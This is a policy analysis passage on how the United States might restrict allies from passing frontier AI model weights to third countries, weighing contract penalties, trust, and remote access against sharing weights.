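A no-retransfer clause is meant to stop an ally from deliberately passing a model's weights to a third country. It matters more now that the Diffusion Rule is gone, because a contract may be the clearest restriction on an allied company that wants to share closed weights this way. An ally that had trained a model further on its own data might claim the result as its own, as Israel did with its missiles, so the clause should cover modified copies and models trained on the original's answers. It should also cover remote access, since an ally could let a rival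 use the model without sending the weights.

Promises alone have a poor record. Israel became much more careful about China only after Washington had shown that it would suspend military cooperation.

Agreeing on penalties in advance could make the threat of punishment more believable, but the penalties would have to be large. Suppose a government could gain $2 billion by passing on a model, and Washington had a 20 percent chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. If the chance of discovery were only 5 percent, it would have to exceed $40 billion. Few contracts could impose such a fine, but losing access to future models, chips and weapons could cost an ally that much.

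The threat to cut off an ally's access is hard to carry out. Washington has approved billions of dollars in new arms sales to partners while still investigating them, so an ally might doubt that it would lose access. An automatic suspension would be more credible, but it could punish a government that had honestly reported a theft, which would give allies a reason to hide leaks. It would make sense to set a much lower penalty for leaks that an ally reports promptly.

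### Should the United States share its best models?

One argument for sharing models with allies is that models that find software flaws can help them repair those flaws before an attacker strikes. Allied banks, hospitals and armies run much of the same software as American ones. More than 170 technology executives made a similar point in an open letter against the June order, warning that it took the strongest tools away from defenders. Allies benefit when Americans find and fix flaws in shared software, but this doesn't protect systems that only allies use.

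The other main argument is about trust. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden disclosed American surveillance in 2013, compares the order to those disclosures. After them, European customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and Europe's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data across the Atlantic. Kerry reports that some 46 countries are now putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control.

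Kerry is right that the distrust lasted, but its effect was limited, since Europe still depends heavily on American technology more than a decade later. The danger may be greater this time because a free alternative exists. An allied company that fears another cutoff can download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 and run it on its own computers. The model would be less capable, especially at hacking, but no one else could switch it off.

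Allies' dependence on American suppliers also gives Washington influence over them, as it did in the Phalcon dispute. An ally that built its own models, or used Chinese ones, would have less to lose by ignoring American objections. If Washington uses this influence often, or against allies that have done nothing wrong, it gives allies a reason to reduce that dependence.

The main argument for withholding a model is that Washington can release it later but cannot recall leaked weights from China. Even a short delay could help, because the model's most dangerous abilities may be harmful only until defenders repair the flaws it can find. If American officials cannot tell which allied users are trustworthy, starting with a small group is reasonable. The government asked OpenAI to do something similar with GPT-5.6, which went first to a few approved partners on June 26.

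These arguments support different policies for access and for weights. Remote access provides most of the defensive benefit without putting the weights at risk in an allied country. The June order is therefore hard to justify as protection against an ally's leaks. It is easier to defend as an emergency response to misuse, although the evidence that Fable 5 offered attackers something new was weak. Handing over weights needs a much stronger reason, such as a military system that must work offline. For an ally that mainly fears a sudden cutoff, a binding promise of several months' notice might be enough and would be much safer than a copy of the weights.

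Delays put allies at a disadvantage when models improve so quickly. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, about three months after its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not yet use.
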